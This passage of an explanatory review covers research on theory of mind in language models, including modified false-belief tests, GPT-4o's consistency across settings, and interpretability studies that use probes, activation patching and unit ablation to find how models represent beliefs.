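Later models handle most of these changes. De Haan and colleagues wrote new versions of all eight altered stories, so that models could not have memorised them, and reported results for seven. On five of the seven, GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini scored between 85 and 100 per cent, and Claude with thinking off scored 70 per cent. On the other two, every model scored zero except GPT-5, which got half marks on one.

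In one of these two stories, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, Lin moves it onto a suitcase, and Adu comes back. The expected answer is that Adu will look on the suitcase, because he can see the flower when he walks in. Claude called the story a classic false-belief task and answered "the chest". De Haan and colleagues suggest that the models can't picture the room. But unlike Ullman, they never say that Adu looks around, and they do say that he doesn't know what happened while he was away. "The chest" is a reasonable answer about the moment he comes in, so the scores of zero are weak evidence against these models.

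### The same problem in another setting

Someone with a general understanding of minds should be able to apply it in an unfamiliar setting. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two problems that have the same logical structure. In one, Jason can take fruit from a box beside him or a basket about 50 steps away. In the other, a visitor to a film festival can see a film that starts in 5 minutes or one that starts in 90. The researchers asked GPT-4o what the character would do for every combination of his beliefs and preferences.

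In both settings, GPT-4o agreed best with a formal model that combines beliefs, wishes and costs. But its predictions in the two settings correlated at only 0.48. When it inferred beliefs and wishes from the character's action, its inferences correlated across the settings at 0.78 for beliefs but only 0.18 for wishes.

Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has no abstract model of minds. Some mismatch was likely anyway, because a sensible person might mind a 90-minute wait more than a short walk. That explains the 0.18 less convincingly, since what someone likes shouldn't depend so much on whether they are choosing between fruits or films. The results come from one model in November 2024 and concern only its answers.

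### Where a model keeps a belief

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Zhu and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the activations of two 7-billion-parameter models as they processed false-belief stories. The probes could identify both what the main character believed and what was true, so the models evidently represented the two separately.

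A probe shows that information is present, but the model may not use it. Researchers can test whether it does by changing the activations and checking whether the answer changes. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, did this with sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They copied small parts of a model's internal state from one item to another in the 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo 2.

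One part, called the value slot, holds the colour. Replacing its contents changed answers about the real cup nearly as much as answers about Anna's belief, so the slot doesn't record whether a colour is real or only believed. Another part, the router, acts when the question is asked and determines which of the two colours the model reports. Changing the router could switch the answer from blue to red without bringing in a colour from the other item. The routers for belief and for reality were largely separate.

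The model used the same slot for beliefs it had to infer. For example, a text might say that Anna saw Ben paint the cup blue but didn't see it being repainted red, without stating what colour she thinks it is. Changing whom the observer had seen changed the model's answer in 99 per cent of such cases.

These models therefore use general storage and treat belief separately only when they answer. Even the router may not be specific to minds, because a companion paper by the same researchers reports the same arrangement for fiction, other times and counterfactuals. The evidence comes from a small set of very simple sentences about who believes what, and the models didn't have to predict what Anna would do or work out what she meant by a remark.

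### Disabling units that respond to beliefs

*On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether theory of mind and pragmatics rely on some of the same parts of a model. It first compares the scores of 48 models, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 22 theory-of-mind datasets and 16 pragmatic ones. Models that did well on one kind of test tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.68.

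Models that do well on one task tend to do well on others, so the researchers also measured general language ability with two tests. BLiMP tests whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, and SNLI tests whether it can tell if one sentence follows from another. After the researchers controlled for model size and type of training, theory-of-mind scores predicted pragmatic scores better than these language scores did. This makes it less likely that the correlation comes only from knowing English. It could still come from general reasoning or world knowledge, which this comparison did not control for.

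Tsvilodub and colleagues then used a method from neuroscience to look for the parts of 20 of the models that are involved in theory of mind. Neuroscientists locate such regions in the brain by comparing activity during stories that require theory of mind with activity during similar stories that don't. The researchers had GPT-5 write new stories modelled on those from brain studies. In one, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl, and Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out. In a matching control story, a printed bus schedule is out of date.

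For each unit (one of the numbers that a layer of the model outputs), they compared its average activation on the two kinds of story:

$$t = \frac{\bar a_T - \bar a_C}{\sqrt{s_T^2/n_T + s_C^2/n_C}}$$

Here $\bar a_T$ and $\bar a_C$ are the average activations for theory-of-mind and control stories, $s^2$ is the variance of the activations and $n$ is the number of stories. Where the stories came in matched pairs, the researchers used a paired version of the test. A large positive or negative $t$ means the unit responds differently to the two kinds of story. The researchers selected the units with a significant difference, up to 1 per cent of the total, and disabled them by setting their activations to zero. For comparison, they disabled the same number of units whose responses to the two kinds of story differed least.

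The table shows the average loss of accuracy across all models and methods of locating units, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets. The values appear to be in log-odds, the usual scale for this kind of analysis.

| Skill | Loss with the located units disabled | Extra loss compared with the control units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theory of mind | 0.25 (0.14 to 0.35) | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) |
| Pragmatics | 0.30 (0.20 to 0.39) | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) |
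| General language | 0.13 (−0.10 to 0.35) | |

Disabling units chosen for their response to minds thus impaired pragmatics at least as much as theory of mind. But it did only slightly more damage than disabling the control units. On this scale, a model with 60 per cent accuracy on theory of mind would fall to about 54 per cent without the located units, and to about 55 per cent without the control units.

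Performance on general language did not reliably drop, but the 0.17 difference between that loss and the loss for pragmatics wasn't reliable either, so the units may matter for language as a whole. The result also depended on which stories the researchers used to locate the units. The predicted pattern appeared with stories about beliefs and about economic games, but not with stories about what a speaker intends, which should matter most for pragmatics. The researchers call this puzzling.

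Tsvilodub and colleagues describe their evidence for shared mechanisms as suggestive, which seems right. Some of the pragmatic tests may not need theory of mind, as with the psychologists' items that Hu, Floyd and colleagues used. Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested some of the models on keeping track of objects as they move, and disabling the located units hurt that skill about as much as it hurt pragmatics and theory of mind.

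### Beliefs, photographs and Python code

*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) examines how a model solves false-belief stories. It uses the fact that a photograph can be out of date, just like a belief, but doesn't involve a mind. The experiments covered three kinds of problem and mainly used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

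- **Belief:** Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue. After she has gone, Bob drives it to Juniper Lane. Where would Alice go to find it?
- **Photograph:** Someone photographs the truck on Elm Avenue before Bob moves it. Where does the photograph show it?
- **Code:** A Python program sets `b = a.copy()` and then changes `a`. What does `b` contain?

In all three problems, the right answer is the old value. Each problem also had a version in which the right answer is the new value, because Alice sees the truck move, the photographer arrives later, or the program sets `b = a`, which makes `b` change along with `a`.

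The researchers examined the model's 1,920 attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words to the current position. They took one head's output from one version of a problem, inserted it into another version, and measured how far the answer moved. Let $\Delta$ be the model's raw score for the alternative answer minus its score for the correct one. The effect of a head is then

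$$s = \Delta_{\text{after}} - \Delta_{\text{before}}$$

Two largely separate groups of heads had strong effects. Those in the middle-to-late layers signalled whether the belief, photograph or copy still matched the world, and those in later layers retrieved the answer. When both the match and the answer changed, each head's effect correlated at 0.98 with the sum of its effects in the two separate experiments. The result for beliefs was similar in a second model, Gemma 2 27B.

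The same heads detected the mismatch in all three kinds of problem. The pattern of effects for beliefs correlated at 0.76 with the pattern for photographs and at 0.87 with the pattern for code. The researchers also extracted the mismatch signal from one kind of problem and added it to another. The table shows how strongly the transferred signal pushed the model towards the alternative answer, relative to a signal from the same kind of problem.

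| Problem | Signal from beliefs | Signal from photographs | Signal from code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photograph | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

On the belief problems, a signal from photographs worked slightly better than one from other belief stories. The lower figures for photographs and code suggest that the signal is only partly shared across the different kinds of problem. When the researchers removed a similar signal from false-belief stories just before the later heads, those heads shifted attention from the old location to the new one. The mismatch signal therefore seems to direct the model's attention to the answer.

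This is good evidence that Qwen wasn't just repeating memorised stories about Sally, since a Python program has no characters or plot. It also shows that a model can pass a false-belief test using mechanisms that aren't specific to beliefs, though Sahin and colleagues don't rule out additional belief-specific mechanisms. Their stories followed only three templates, and none required the model to work out anyone's intentions or wishes.

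### How both results can hold

Tsvilodub and colleagues asked whether theory of mind and pragmatics share parts, while Sahin and colleagues asked whether the parts that solve false-belief stories are used only for reasoning about minds. The two skills could share parts that also have other uses. To interpret Jonathan's remark about the cold, a model could track the state of the heater when he last saw it separately from its current state. Distinguishing a truck in a photograph from the truck as it is now requires the same kind of tracking. This ability would help with false-belief stories and some remarks, so damaging it would hurt both skills, even though it isn't specific to minds. The effect on object tracking fits this explanation.

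The two studies may have found different parts, though. The control stories for belief included outdated schedules, so a unit that responds equally to outdated beliefs and outdated schedules would not have stood out. Some of the units that Tsvilodub and colleagues located could therefore be more closely tied to people. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (Getachew and Saparov, 2025) also reports that some models reasoned more accurately about a person than about an inanimate object in computer-generated stories. Purely general machinery should be equally accurate for both, unless the models were more used to reading about people.

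Most of pragmatics also requires more than detecting a mismatch. After Laura looks at two of the three letters, her knowledge is incomplete but not out of date. The father in the car isn't mistaken about anything, and the listener has to work out his attitude. Sahin and colleagues gave the models no remarks to interpret, so we can't tell from their study whether the same heads help with either case.

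If models use general mechanisms to reason about minds, that doesn't necessarily make them different from people. The usual view, as Sahin and colleagues explain, is that people have brain regions devoted to this reasoning. One of them, the right temporoparietal junction, responds more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs, maps or signs. This contrast is the best reason to think that people solve the problem differently from Qwen, but some researchers have questioned it. Alicia Callejas and colleagues, for example, asked whether such comparisons test theory of mind or working memory. Even if the region is specialised, people need ordinary memory to recall where Sally left her sandwich. Tsvilodub and colleagues add that people may often use heuristics that take less effort than reasoning explicitly about others.

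Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, found that both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief when a sentence began "John thinks the book is in the" than when it began "John looks for the book in the". The effect in people was well within the range found across the 41 open-weight models in the study, so people could in principle have picked it up from language alone. Only 14 of the models responded reliably to whether John had seen someone move the book, and this effect was considerably larger in people than in any model. The best models reached 74.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.7 per cent for people, and larger models generally did better. The largest model in the main sample had only about 32 billion parameters, so the gap may not hold for the leading models of 2026.
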